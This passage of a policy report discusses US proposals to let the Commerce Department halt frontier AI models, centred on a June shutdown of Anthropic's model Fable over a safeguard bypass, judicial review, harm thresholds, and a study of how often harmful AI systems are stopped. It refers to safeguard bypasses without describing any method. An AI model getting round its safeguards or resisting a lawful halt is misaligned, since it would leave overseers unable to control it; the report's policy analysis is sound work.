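Anthropic replies that the government should have such a power, but only under rules that prevent abuse. On the night of the June shutdown, it asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by Perez. Because every frontier model has bypasses, a low or vague threshold would let officials suspend any of them, and so choose which company to punish. Rozenshtein saw some of this danger in the June letter, which he thought lacked standards and rested on "contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

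The numbers in Anthropic's draft are poor evidence of the company's obvious interest in a weak law. Obernolte and Trahan use almost the same numbers in the FRONTIER Act, and press accounts trace Anthropic's wording to California's SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, AFP reports. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to get a judge's approval before taking any action, and it also covers fewer kinds of weapon.

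A lower threshold would probably not have changed the result in June. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the added harm was close to zero, below even a $100 million threshold. If Sacks was right, the possible harm was well above $1 billion. The two sides disagreed about what the bypass could do, so who would examine the evidence, and how soon, mattered more than the threshold.

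Congress could let Commerce halt a model within hours on limited evidence, but require a judge to approve any extension beyond a short period, such as 72 hours. None of the published proposals works this way. If a halt costs $20 million a day, as in the earlier invented example, a mistaken order would cost $60 million over three days, compared with $900 million over 45 days.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

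Who may order a halt would matter little if companies reliably stopped dangerous systems themselves. Perez checked about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm for evidence of such stops. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident, following a protocol fixed in advance. About 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis showed no sign that the system was stopped.

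The analysis also identified what was missing when someone could have stopped a system but nobody did. This was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. The June case resembles the first group, because Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours and the doubt was about the government's right to make it do so.

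The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop dangerous systems, because a system stopped in time may cause no harm and so never enter a collection of harmful incidents. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction. Operators stop 500 before they cause harm and another 100 afterwards, but never stop the other 400. The collection would include only the 500 harmful cases, 400 of them (80 per cent) without a stop, although the true share is 40 per cent. Reports may also fail to mention a stop, and some harms, such as a single false statement, are over before anyone can intervene.

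Using two models as coders guards against errors that only one makes, but not against errors they share. If each wrongly codes 10 per cent of incidents and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of incidents. That share could approach 10 per cent if the same misleading news reports mislead both models. Judgements about what could have stopped a system are even less reliable, because they concern events that did not happen and so cannot be observed.

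Perez's survey of forty governance instruments relies on written rules and avoids most of these problems. It found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and no instrument fully explained how to coordinate a stop or what a company must preserve. The Kill Switch Act would partly address the second gap by requiring companies to keep a halted model's weights and operating records. Perez also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence for a stop, but CAISI had no such right in June.

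### The bills in December 2026

According to the latest published accounts, neither House bill had left committee by late November. Both will lapse in January if Congress does not pass them first. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then.

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the next Congress and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would bar states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but no new bill text.

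Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier-model safety rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump, whose administration issued the June order, has encouraged the industry to police itself.
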